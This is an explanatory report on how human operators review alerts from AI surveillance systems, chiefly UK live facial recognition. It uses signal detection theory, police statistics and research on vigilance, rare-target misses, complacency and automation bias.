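# Human review of AI surveillance alerts and how operators differ in attention and trust

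## What does an operator do when a surveillance system raises an alert?

Automated surveillance systems search video or images for things their owners have chosen, such as a face on a police list, an object shaped like a gun, or a person lingering by a fence. When the software finds a match, it issues an alert, which a person called the operator usually reviews before anyone acts on it. The operator's decision to accept or reject the alert is called adjudication. Governments present this review as the protection against the software's mistakes. In its public guide *Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2025), the UK government promises that "a trained police officer will always check what the system has found", which is supposed to make a wrongful arrest far less likely.

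The best-documented case in Britain is live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Retrospective facial recognition, a separate tool, searches for a face from a recording after a crime. POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using the live version in March 2026, with a national rollout planned. Several forces publish their procedures, so a reader can follow a single alert from beginning to end.

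### From the watchlist to the pavement

Before switching on the cameras, officers put together a watchlist of people they want to find: suspects, people who have skipped court, sex offenders living under restrictions, and sometimes missing children. Most of the pictures are custody photographs. The Metropolitan Police's list has about 17,000 people, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Smaller forces use far shorter lists. Surrey Police's *Policy Document for the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Technology* (2025), which also covers Sussex, gives about 1,000 images as typical. The choice of photograph matters because the operator will later compare it with the camera image. Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office command that looks for people in breach of deportation orders, tells its staff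 to consider whether a face has aged since the picture was taken.

The software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a template, and scores how similar two templates are. If the score passes a set threshold, the system issues an alert. Some police systems use 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones. The National Physical Laboratory, an independent testing body, examined the algorithm that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use. At their settings, the software picked out 89% of watchlist faces and wrongly flagged at most one passer-by in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 images. Surrey Police report that the same tests produced no false alerts at 0.64, though raising the threshold to that level would miss more wanted people. Whoever sets the threshold therefore roughly decides how many false alerts operators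 see.

People walk through the zone of recognition, the area where the camera gets a sharp enough picture. For nearly everyone, no score reaches the threshold and the software deletes the template at once. When a score does reach it, the operator gets the face from the video, the photograph from the watchlist and perhaps the score. The system may also show why the police are interested in the person, as it does under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026). An operator can therefore know what the wanted person is suspected of while still judging the likeness. The operator decides whether the two images show the same person. In retrospective searches, the Metropolitan Police instead give the user a ranked list of candidates, each with its score.

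Here, "operator" means whoever judges the images, whatever their job title. British police forces split the work between a live facial recognition (LFR) operator, who runs the equipment and assesses alerts, and an engagement officer, who decides whether to approach the person. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of the national guidance, assigns adjudication to the engagement officer, with the LFR operator helping as needed. Both are meant to allow for things that could mislead the software, such as a hat, a lowered head, glare or rain. Immigration Enforcement staff work in a longer chain. A police officer reviews the images first and refers a match to an immigration officer. If the immigration officer agrees, a description goes to a third officer, who approaches the passenger. Under the written rule, an alert must never lead automatically to a stop.

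None of the police procedures quoted here sets a time limit in seconds. Surrey Police require only that the software be quick enough for officers to respond before the person has moved too far away. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the Metropolitan Police, told the BBC, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that creating a template and checking it takes less than a second. The remaining time is for people to respond, and it is short because the person may be walking away. At an ordinary pace of about 1.4 metres a second, a person is some 40 metres away after half a minute, and possibly round a corner.

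If the operator decides to act on the alert, officers stop the person and check their identity through questions, documents and sometimes fingerprints. A correct alert often leads only to a conversation. Reuters watched such stops in Victoria, central London, in May 2026. Within an hour, the system alerted an officer in the control van, and colleagues on the street briefly questioned a man and let him go. The alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, and there was no warrant for his arrest. Half an hour later, officers handcuffed a man after a second alert.

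Police may eventually stop using vans for live facial recognition. In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police tried cameras on lampposts, with staff monitoring the system remotely and officers waiting nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that police made 173 arrests during the six-month pilot, while more than 470,000 people passed the cameras.

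### What each mistake costs

In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on his later challenge to the force's policy, describes the stop. The software had matched Thompson with his brother, who was on bail on suspicion of seriously assaulting Thompson. The officers doubted that he was the man on the list, but they still questioned him, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. The encounter lasted about 30 minutes, according to Vickers in PoliticsHome, and ended when Thompson showed a photo of his passport. The police later agreed to pay him a settlement, but the challenge to the policy failed.

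Brothers are hard for anyone to tell apart. It is more troubling that doubt did not end the matter. Once officers had accepted the alert enough to approach Thompson, he had to show that he was someone else.

Most wrong acceptances do less harm than that. According to Metropolitan Police figures in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the system falsely flagged ten people, eight of them black, between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers spoke to six of them for under five minutes each, did not stop the other four, and arrested nobody. Chiswick told Reuters that officers had determined all ten alerts to be incorrect. Both accounts can be true only if officers identified many of the errors in the street, after stopping the person. The operator rejected at most four of the ten false alerts, and possibly fewer, since officers may have failed to stop some of those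 four people because they lost sight of them. Ten cases are too few to support a rate, but they show that a lack of arrests from false alerts does not mean the operator caught them.

When an operator wrongly rejects an alert, officers can miss someone dangerous. The UK government factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes how an alert led officers to David Cheneler, a 73-year-old sex offender, as he walked with a six-year-old girl. Officers would not have stopped him if the operator had decided that the two images showed different men. Cheneler was carrying a knife, and a court order barred him from being alone with any child under 14. He went to prison for two years.

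Officers check an accepted alert within minutes by asking the person who they are. Nobody checks rejected alerts, so operators hear about the alerts they wrongly accept but seldom about those they wrongly reject. Surrey Police even define a false alert as one that the operator rejects from the images alone (if officers learn of the mistake only after a stop, it becomes a "confirmed false alert"). An operator who wrongly rejects a correct alert therefore adds one to the count of the software's errors.

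Operators also get little practice at rejecting alerts. According to POST, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, so about one in 208 was false. At that rate, an operator who handled ten alerts a shift would see a false one roughly every 21 shifts. On the railways, Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police had scanned more than 500,000 faces, with only one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

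### Guns, behaviour and baggage

Weapon-detection software searches ordinary camera footage for the shape of a gun and sends the operator a still frame or a short clip. The operator has no second picture to compare it with, and must decide quickly whether a few dark pixels in someone's hand are a pistol or a phone. Wrongly rejecting the alert may leave a gunman free to move, while wrongly accepting it may send armed police towards an unarmed person.

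With behaviour detection, an operator may see clearly what someone is doing but not know why. Suppose the software flags a man who has stood beside a cash machine for ten minutes. The operator can confirm this without knowing whether he is a thief or is waiting for a friend. Checking his identity would not settle the question, and two careful operators can reasonably disagree.

X-ray baggage screening is the least pressured of these tasks in one respect, because the bag stays where it is. The screener typically has seconds per image but can send a doubtful bag to a colleague, who opens it. That check takes little effort and is close to conclusive. Screeners also look at bags that the software has not marked, a duty with no equivalent for operators of live facial recognition.

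### How people lean on automation

Researchers who study people working with automated systems use several terms that everyday speech runs together.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of relying on one's own check of the evidence. For example, an operator may notice that the ears in two images differ but accept the alert because the software called it a match. Some British investigators using retrospective searches seem to have shown the same bias. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account of an official inspection, describes a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

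*Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. For example, after a hundred correct alerts in a row, an operator might accept the next one after barely looking at the watchlist photograph. When only one alert in 208 is false, some reduction in checking may be sensible, so calling an operator complacent requires a judgement about how much checking is justified to prevent a wrongful stop.

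*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the system will do its job. An operator who expects the camera to match faces as well in heavy rain as in daylight trusts it, perhaps too much. People also have a general inclination to trust automated systems, called *trust propensity*, before they know a particular one, and a recruit on a first shift has little else to base trust on. Operators' actions may not reflect how much they trust the system. For example, an operator may privately doubt the software but still accept every alert because the sergeant expects it.

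*Compliance* means acting when the system raises an alert, as when an operator sends officers after a man the system has flagged. *Reliance* means assuming that nothing is wrong when the system is silent, as when a guard with weapon-detection software stops looking at the camera feeds because no alert has sounded.

### Filtering false alerts and catching misses

The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because "human review" can mean two jobs: rejecting the system's mistaken alerts and noticing what it should have flagged but did not. A baggage screener does both. In live facial recognition, the second job is close to impossible by design. As Holgate and Farbey explained, the software blurs every face that has not set off an alert, so nobody watching the footage can see the people it has passed over. The blurring protects the crowd's privacy, but it also means that if the software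 finds 89% of the watchlist faces that go by, reviewers cannot recover the other 11%, however skilled or attentive they are. Police learn about misses only through staged tests. Surrey Police put volunteers on a special watchlist, walk them past the camera and count how many set off an alert.

Official assurances about filtering alerts refer to "a trained officer", as though any trained officer would do. The system applies the same threshold to everyone who walks past on a given afternoon, but the standard for accepting an alert can vary between operators. Imagine two operators who work alternate days, one of whom rejects eight false alerts in ten and the other two in ten. If they see equal numbers of false alerts, their force can truthfully report that review removes half of them. But the same person, wrongly flagged by the same software, would have a 20% chance of being stopped on the first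 operator's shift and an 80% chance on the second's. This gap might come from the operators' skill at telling faces apart (sensitivity) or from their general readiness to accept alerts (criterion).

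## How can we tell whether a reviewer adds anything?

Suppose a police force stopped reviewing alerts for a month and sent officers after every one. They would stop some innocent people whom an operator would have left alone, but also reach some wanted people whom an operator would have wrongly dismissed. The difference between that month and a normal one is what review adds, and it could be negative. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose much the same test for any AI system, in which human oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that reviewers can introduce their own errors and biases. They also treat catching the system's errors as a lower bar than "synergy", where the person and the software together do better than either alone.

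A force can hardly run that experiment on the public, so the evidence has to come from operators' decisions. Two proportions describe these decisions. H is the share of true alerts that an operator accepts, and F is the share of false alerts they accept. A perfect operator would have an H of 1 and an F of 0. When officials promise that an officer will catch the software's mistakes, they are only making a promise about F. But an operator who rejected every alert would also have an F of 0, and would miss every wanted person.

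### Skill and leniency

An operator may accept few false alerts because they are good at comparing faces, or because they are reluctant to accept any alert. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed in the 1950s, partly from work on radar, separates these two explanations. It assumes that each alert gives the operator an impression of how alike the two faces are. True alerts give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a wanted man may look little like his custody photograph and a stranger may closely resemble it. The theory models the impressions from true and false alerts as two bell curves of the same width. The operator sets a cut-off and accepts any pair of faces that seems more alike than that.

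Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies from the midpoint between the peaks. Both follow from H and F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.98) is 2.05. An operator who accepts true and false alerts equally often has a d′ of 0 and does no better than chance. With a d′ of 1.21, an operator shown one true and one false alert side by side would pick out the true one about 80% of the time. A negative c means the operator tends to accept alerts, a positive c means the operator tends to reject them, and a c of 0 means the operator leans neither way.

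Now imagine three operators who each handle 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are true and 100 false.

| Operator | H | F | False alerts rejected (of 100) | True alerts rejected (of 900) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.80 | 20 | 18 | 1.21 | −1.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.356 | 64 | 180 | 1.21 | −0.24 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.678 | 32 | 90 | 0.82 | −0.87 |

Operators A and B are equally good at telling true alerts from false ones. They differ in how far they trust the software: A needs little convincing, while B wants to see a strong likeness. B therefore catches three times as many false alerts as A but loses ten times as many true ones. (The criterion records only A's leniency, whatever the reason for it.)

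Operator C judges alerts exactly as B does when C looks at them, but accepts half of them without looking. Of the true alerts, C accepts that half plus 80% of the rest, or 90% in all. The same calculation for the false alerts gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.356, or about 68%. With these totals, C's d′ appears to fall to 0.82, though C is as good as B at comparing faces. A supervisor who read 0.82 as a lack of skill might send C on a face-comparison course, which would not help because C differs from B only in attention. Another operator could reach the same totals by studying every pair carefully but judging less accurately. Decision times would help to distinguish these two operators, because C would make half of the decisions almost immediately.

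### Whether the trade is worth making

If we score these operators by the share of alerts they get right, the one who catches the most false alerts comes last, because true alerts outnumber false ones nine to one. Operator A gets 902 of the 1,000 decisions right, C gets 842 and B gets 784. With no review, 900 would be correct.

Raw accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, which few people would. Let s be the harm done by acting on a false alert and m the harm done by losing a true one. Review does more good than harm when

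(false alerts rejected) × s > (true alerts rejected) × m

Operator A is worth having if 20 × s exceeds 18 × m, which means a wrongful stop must be at least 0.9 times as bad as a lost match. B is worth having only if it is at least 2.8 times as bad. Replacing A with B would catch 44 more false alerts and lose 162 more true ones, which makes sense only if a wrongful stop is about 3.7 times as bad as a lost match. Reasonable people will disagree about this ratio. Most wrongful stops are shorter than Shaun Thompson's, and many true alerts concern someone far less dangerous than David Cheneler.

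The balance also depends on how often the software is wrong. POST's figures for London in 2024–25 show that only ten of 2,077 alerts were false. Given that mix, operator A would reject two false alerts and 41 true ones, and B about six false alerts and 413 true ones. A wrongful stop would have to be some 20 times as bad as a lost match to justify A's review, and more than 60 times as bad to justify B's. An operator with a d′ of 1.21 could not solve this by being extremely lenient, because one who rejected only one true alert in 1,000 would catch just 3% of the false ones.

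The d′ of 1.21 is invented, and real operators may do much better. But as the software improves, an operator with any fixed level of skill has fewer mistakes to catch and more chances to dismiss correct alerts.

### Oversight as error detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make the fullest case for thinking about human oversight in these terms. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if people can reliably detect the system's errors, which depends on their sensitivity and response bias. Response bias, which corresponds to the criterion, is the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of evidence for it. They sort the influences on both into features of the task, the system and the person. In a police van, for instance, poor light would make it harder to tell two faces apart, while an order never to miss a sex offender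 would change how alike the faces had to look before the operator accepted a match.

Langer and colleagues reverse the definitions used in the example above. They treat errors as the signal to detect, so a "hit" is the rejection of a false alert and a "false alarm" is the rejection of a true one. For the same decisions, the new hit rate is 1 − F and the new false-alarm rate is 1 − H, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c. Operator A's c of −1.45, a strong readiness to accept alerts, becomes +1.45, a strong reluctance to report errors. Anyone comparing studies therefore has to check which definitions each one uses.

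"Error" in this account covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. The theory needs an extra step for unfairness because, unlike whether two photographs show the same man, it is not simply a matter of fact. It depends on a standard that somebody has to choose, and two operators with different standards will disagree about which alerts were errors. Operators are also badly placed to see some kinds of unfairness. Most of the people London's system wrongly flagged were black, but no single alert shows that pattern. Gaube and colleagues assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to a slower layer of oversight, which uses figures gathered over days or weeks.

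The theory has two weaknesses that matter for surveillance. It assumes that the operator looks at every alert, so it misdescribes operator C. Also, d′ depends on the set of alerts as well as the operator. If a force raises its threshold, the remaining false alerts will tend to be the closest lookalikes, and every operator's d′ may fall even if their skill hasn't changed. This means d′ can't be used to rank operators from forces with different thresholds.

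Still, measuring skill and leniency separately reveals effects that simpler measures miss. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain a word puzzle rather than a face comparison. In each round, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a named theme was present among them. They did ten practice rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without. Some had no help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternatives. A last group got no recommendation but could explore the evidence with the AI's help.

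The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or d′, but they did differ in criterion (c). People who saw a recommendation accepted themes on weaker evidence than people working alone, a difference in c of 0.19 for the recommendation alone and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation used roughly the same criterion as people with no help. Participants who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d′, but their c was no different, which also suggests that the two measures track different things.

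A shift of 0.19 would lead operator B to accept 43 of the 100 false alerts instead of 36, so seven more people would face a wrongful stop. The figure can't be applied directly to policing, because the participants were members of the public solving puzzles with nothing at stake. Each person also completed just twenty rounds, which makes the estimate of d′ noisy, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in skill. The finding is still troubling, because every alert that an operator of live facial recognition reviews is itself a recommendation.

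### Too few false alerts to measure anyone

Police forces can't calculate both H and F for each operator from their own records because, although they have plenty of alerts, too few of them are false.

Western Australia ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition from June to October 2026, modelled largely on the Metropolitan Police's approach. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and produced 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force reports its error rate as 0.00065% of faces scanned, which is equivalent to 3.1% of alerts. In London, the equivalent figures are 0.0003% of faces and 0.5% of alerts.

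False alerts can validly be counted as a share of faces scanned, which gives a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged, or as a share of all alerts, which is the figure an operator needs when looking at an alert. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) illustrated the difference with a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one. The error rate was 0.081% of faces and 87.5% of alerts.

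How many false alerts would it take to measure one operator? If an operator has judged n of them, the standard error of F, roughly the typical gap between the estimate and the true value, is

√[F(1 − F) / n]

The standard error is largest when F is 0.5, where it takes 100 false alerts to bring it down to 0.05. Even then, if the estimate were 50%, the true value could be anywhere between about 40% and 60%. To see 100 false alerts, a single operator would have to judge roughly 3,200 alerts at Western Australia's rate of one false alert in 32, or roughly 20,800 at London's rate of one in 208.

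One person could not review 20,800 alerts in any useful time. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts from 203 deployments in London, or about ten each. An operator who worked 220 deployments a year would need more than nine years to see 20,800 alerts, and by then the force would surely have changed the software. In Western Australia, an operator who judged every alert in the trial would need eleven such trials to reach that number.

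A gap as wide as the one between operators A and B would show up sooner, after about 20 false alerts each. Even so, testing just those two people would take all the false alerts London produces in four years. Differences in attention are even harder to detect. If operators B and C each judged all 1,000 alerts in the example, the gap between their d′ scores would be only about twice its standard error, which is barely enough to rule out chance.

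The London figures allow a rough estimate for all operators together. The BBC reported that four of the ten false alerts did not lead to a stop. If operators rejected all four, F was 60%. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%, which includes both B's 36% and A's 80%.

More recent records offer even less evidence of what reviewers add. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 33 alerts, none of them false, from four deployments in early January at Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, with the threshold at 0.64. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists 42 alerts, also none false, from six deployments between 19 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. An operator who had worked all ten deployments would have had no false alerts to reject. Both forces publish their figures by deployment,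 not by operator. Greater Manchester did record one false alert in 2025, but according to its *Freedom of Information Request Reference No* (2026), the system had flagged one of the force's own officers while the team was setting up.

The formulas become unreliable when an operator has seen few false alerts. After only one, F must be either 0 or 1, and z is infinite at both. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding a fraction of a case to each count, but with a single false alert the result then depends mostly on the fraction. Older software gave reviewers far more practice with false alerts. According to Big Brother Watch, 150 of the Metropolitan Police's 175 matches from 2016 to May 2023 were false, most of them during the trials of 2016–2019. At that rate, an operator would have seen 100 false alerts after reviewing fewer than 120 alerts in total.

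### Who decided that the alert was false?

Even a large number of alerts would not show whether a reviewer adds anything, because H and F are meaningful only if someone knows which alerts were true. In live facial recognition, that person is often the operator being assessed.

The College of Policing uses the same definition of a false alert as Surrey Police, so any alert an operator rejects counts as the software's error, based only on the operator's judgement. The official count therefore never shows when an operator has wrongly rejected a true alert, and H comes to 100% for every operator.

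The official count would inflate F for operator B, who rejects 64 false alerts and 180 true ones and accepts the remaining 36 false alerts. It would treat the 180 wanted people B let go as false alerts, for a total of 280, of which B caught 244. B would appear to catch 87% of the software's mistakes when the real figure is 64%, and the software would look nearly three times as error-prone as it was.

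The national performance measures don't show whether a reviewer adds anything, because a force could meet all three standards even if its operator paid no attention to the alerts. The College of Policing describes "application accuracy" as the combined result of the technology and the human decision, but measures it with two rates that the human decision hardly affects. The true recognition rate is the share of watchlist members walking past who set off an alert, whatever the operator then does. The false alert rate includes both the mistakes the operator caught and those discovered in the street, so for a given set of false alerts it is the same whether the operator caught all of them or none. A third measure in the College's *Key performance metrics* (2022), recognition time, stops when the alert appears, before the operator reviews it.

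Accepted alerts can also go unchecked. In 2023 or earlier, Big Brother Watch's observers saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and found that the police had sometimes recorded these alerts as true matches. The London and Manchester records now separate confirmed from unconfirmed alerts, and only two of the 75 alerts in the deployments described above were true but unconfirmed. Western Australia's summary is less clear. It lists 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders whom officers spoke to and ten people identified for welfare reasons, or at most 278 outcomes. Adding the nine incorrect alerts still leaves at least five alerts unexplained. The summary also doesn't separate the incorrect alerts that operators rejected from those that officers discovered after a stop.

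If the London force followed the College's definitions and recorded every rejection, its operators rejected at most four of all 2,077 alerts, so they can have wrongly rejected very few true matches. An operator like A would have rejected more than 40 alerts, and one like B more than 400. London's operators may have accepted nearly every alert because true matches are usually obvious, in which case accepting them was right. But someone who accepted every alert without looking would have agreed with the official record 99.5% of the time, so the totals don't show whether the operators checked the alerts carefully.

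The Croydon pilot has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Metropolitan Police reported a single false alert, a claim that the civil liberties group Statewatch's *England* (2026) could not check because the force had not released its full evaluation. The force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes what was apparently the same alert, saying that officers briefly stopped the person, quickly saw the mistake and let them go. The force offers this as reassurance, and the stop does seem to have been short, but this was the only reported mistake that review could have caught, and it still led to a stop.

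The Western Australia Police Force says it reviews incorrect alerts after each deployment. This might catch a wrongly rejected match if a second person compared the images, but the force does not describe what the review involves. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) promises independent audits and reviews of detection accuracy, false positive rates and operational outcomes, but no measure of individual officers' decisions. Even a careful second reviewer would have only the same two images, because the person who could have confirmed their identity would have left the area hours earlier.

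Measuring an operator properly therefore requires test alerts for which the tester already knows the correct answer. Such tests are expensive, and in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the temptation to settle for checklists, which are simple but may not work. Surrey Police's staged tests with volunteers could be used to estimate H if the operator did not know who the volunteers were. They could not be used to estimate F, because the volunteers really are on the list. To estimate F, a force would need to seed test alerts that pair a face with a convincing lookalike.

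## Why do operators stop checking, or stop believing, alerts?

In the earlier example, the lenient operator A and the inattentive operator C both let most false alerts through. A careful operator can become lenient or inattentive over time. Others change in the opposite direction and start dismissing alerts that deserve a proper look. Psychologists have studied these changes since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch radar screens, cockpit instruments or X-ray images, and have found several causes. Some of these causes have opposite effects, so correcting one can introduce another.

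### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators missed more signals as a watch went on. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth described people watching a blank clock face for two hours. A hand moved in equal steps, and they had to report the occasional longer jump. The share of jumps they detected fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour, then more slowly. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the first 75 years of this research, a telephone call during the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

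Researchers still disagree about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, which is a change in criterion. That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from the background, which is a loss of sensitivity. In 2016, Thomson and colleagues offered an explanation for the apparent loss of sensitivity. Their participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. When all the other words named ordinary objects, people made so few false reports that the number could hardly fall further. Growing reluctance therefore showed up only as missed targets, which looked like a loss of sensitivity. The researchers then added lures, which were names of creatures without four legs. When they compared only the targets and the lures, sensitivity held steady and the criterion still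 shifted.

Lapses, when a person isn't attending at all, complicate the dispute. Using a method that allows for them, McCarley and Yamani found lost sensitivity, growing reluctance and lapses together. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a large earlier study, they found lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Operator C's misleadingly low d′ reflects the same difficulty in telling lapses from low sensitivity.

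A guard who watches camera feeds for things the software has missed is doing the same task as Mackworth's subjects. An operator who reviews alerts is more likely to stay attentive, because each alert interrupts the watch much as the telephone call did. But the operator may still lose focus while waiting for an alert, and the waits can be long, since deployments in London produce about ten alerts each.

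*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, approving or rejecting actions that came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Their accuracy stayed at about 90% regardless of how long they had waited or how long they had been working. They responded roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest. They also moved their eyes less and rested them longer on one spot after long waits, whereas they blinked more often and for longer as the session went on.

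The steady accuracy is less reassuring because the analysis left out the roughly one in ten trials in which people gave no response, and some of those may have been lapses. Eye movements predicted whether a response would be fast or slow at best 56% of the time, against 50% by chance, so a police force could not rely on a similar eye-tracking camera to detect when an operator had stopped paying attention.

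### Rare mistakes

People miss things more often when those things are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the experiment that made this *prevalence effect* widely known, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The effect was much larger in a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players missed 8% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

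The low-prevalence effect also occurs in professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, cites evidence of it in radiologists, American airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards, and calls it stubborn. Part of the reason is a shift in criterion, meaning that people who rarely find a target become less willing to report one. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they also fixate on fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

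An operator who reviews mostly accurate alerts rarely sees a false one, so the equivalent of missing a gun is accepting an innocent person as a match. Papesh and Goldinger tested this with faces in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014). They showed people pairs of photographs taken on average a year and a half apart. Participants missed a larger share of the mismatches when 10% of the pairs showed two different people than when half did. Letting them correct an answer or take a second look did not remove the effect. Even a 10% mismatch rate is about twenty times the rate of false alerts in London.

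Some of this shift is reasonable. In the notation of the previous section, s is the harm of acting on a false alert and m is the harm of losing a true one. The criterion that causes the least total harm is

c = ln[(false alerts / true alerts) × (s / m)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an operator with a d′ of 1.21 who considers a wrongful stop ten times as bad as a lost match. If one alert in ten is false, c should be 0.09, and the operator will reject 76% of the false alerts, along with 30% of the true ones. At London's rate of one false alert in 208, c should be −2.50, and the same operator will reject only 3% of the false alerts. The operator's skill and values have not changed. An operator who accepts nearly everything may therefore be responding sensibly to the odds, though this is little comfort to the person whom officers stop.

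The formula assumes that the operator looks at every alert with the same care, which recent work casts doubt on. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed the results of 60 people who searched 1,420 screens for a T among Ls. The T was on 10% of the screens for one group and 50% for the other. A prompt followed a quarter of the screens, asking whether people had been thinking about the search or about something else. The usual prevalence effect appeared, and people were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how rare the target was added little once the researchers took mind wandering into account.

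Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect but not all of it, and their response times support this. When a screen had no T, people in the rare-target group answered faster than the other group, but people whose minds had wandered answered more slowly. Mind wandering therefore cannot explain why people who seldom find a target give up early. The researchers also measured mind wandering rather than causing it, so a third factor, such as tiredness, could have produced both the wandering and the errors.

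The prevalence effect does not always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that rarer lesions did not lead to more misses, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Many alerts may also be easy to judge, but the false ones tend to involve lookalikes. Rarity can even have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what counts as a target as real examples become scarce. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) tries to explain which of the two effects occurs by looking at feedback. Operators of live facial recognition get feedback mainly on the alerts they accept.

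### Steady systems and busy people

Operators have another reason to check less when a system is reliable. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of this. Forty people took part in its flight simulations. In the main condition, participants kept a moving marker on target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the automation missed. For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

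After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose automation kept changing. Complacency in this experiment depended on having other tasks. When people only had to monitor the gauges, the gap disappeared and nearly everyone did well. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) note in their review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, that people who monitored the gauges by hand alongside the other tasks detected over 70% of malfunctions.

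Operators' attention may also drift from the task to unrelated thoughts. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots who had more automation, and no need to interact with it, tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that reliable automation frees attention and so lets the mind wander, though they accept that the mind wandering could come first. If they are right, an operator with no other duties could still become complacent, and the good results from Parasuraman's single-task condition might not last through a long shift.

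Moray and Inagaki raised a different objection to the idea of complacency. An operator who misses a failure may have checked as often as the system's record justified and been unlucky. Eye tracking provides some evidence on this. In several of the studies that Gouraud and colleagues review, people looked at the raw information less often when automation was running than when they did the job themselves. But this doesn't establish how often they needed to look.

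Automation bias is easier to demonstrate, because the operator has evidence that contradicts the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simple flight simulation with gauges that they knew were always right. Half of the students also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. It was highly reliable but sometimes failed to prompt them or gave a wrong instruction. When it failed to prompt them about an event, students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for the same events among students without the computer. When it gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

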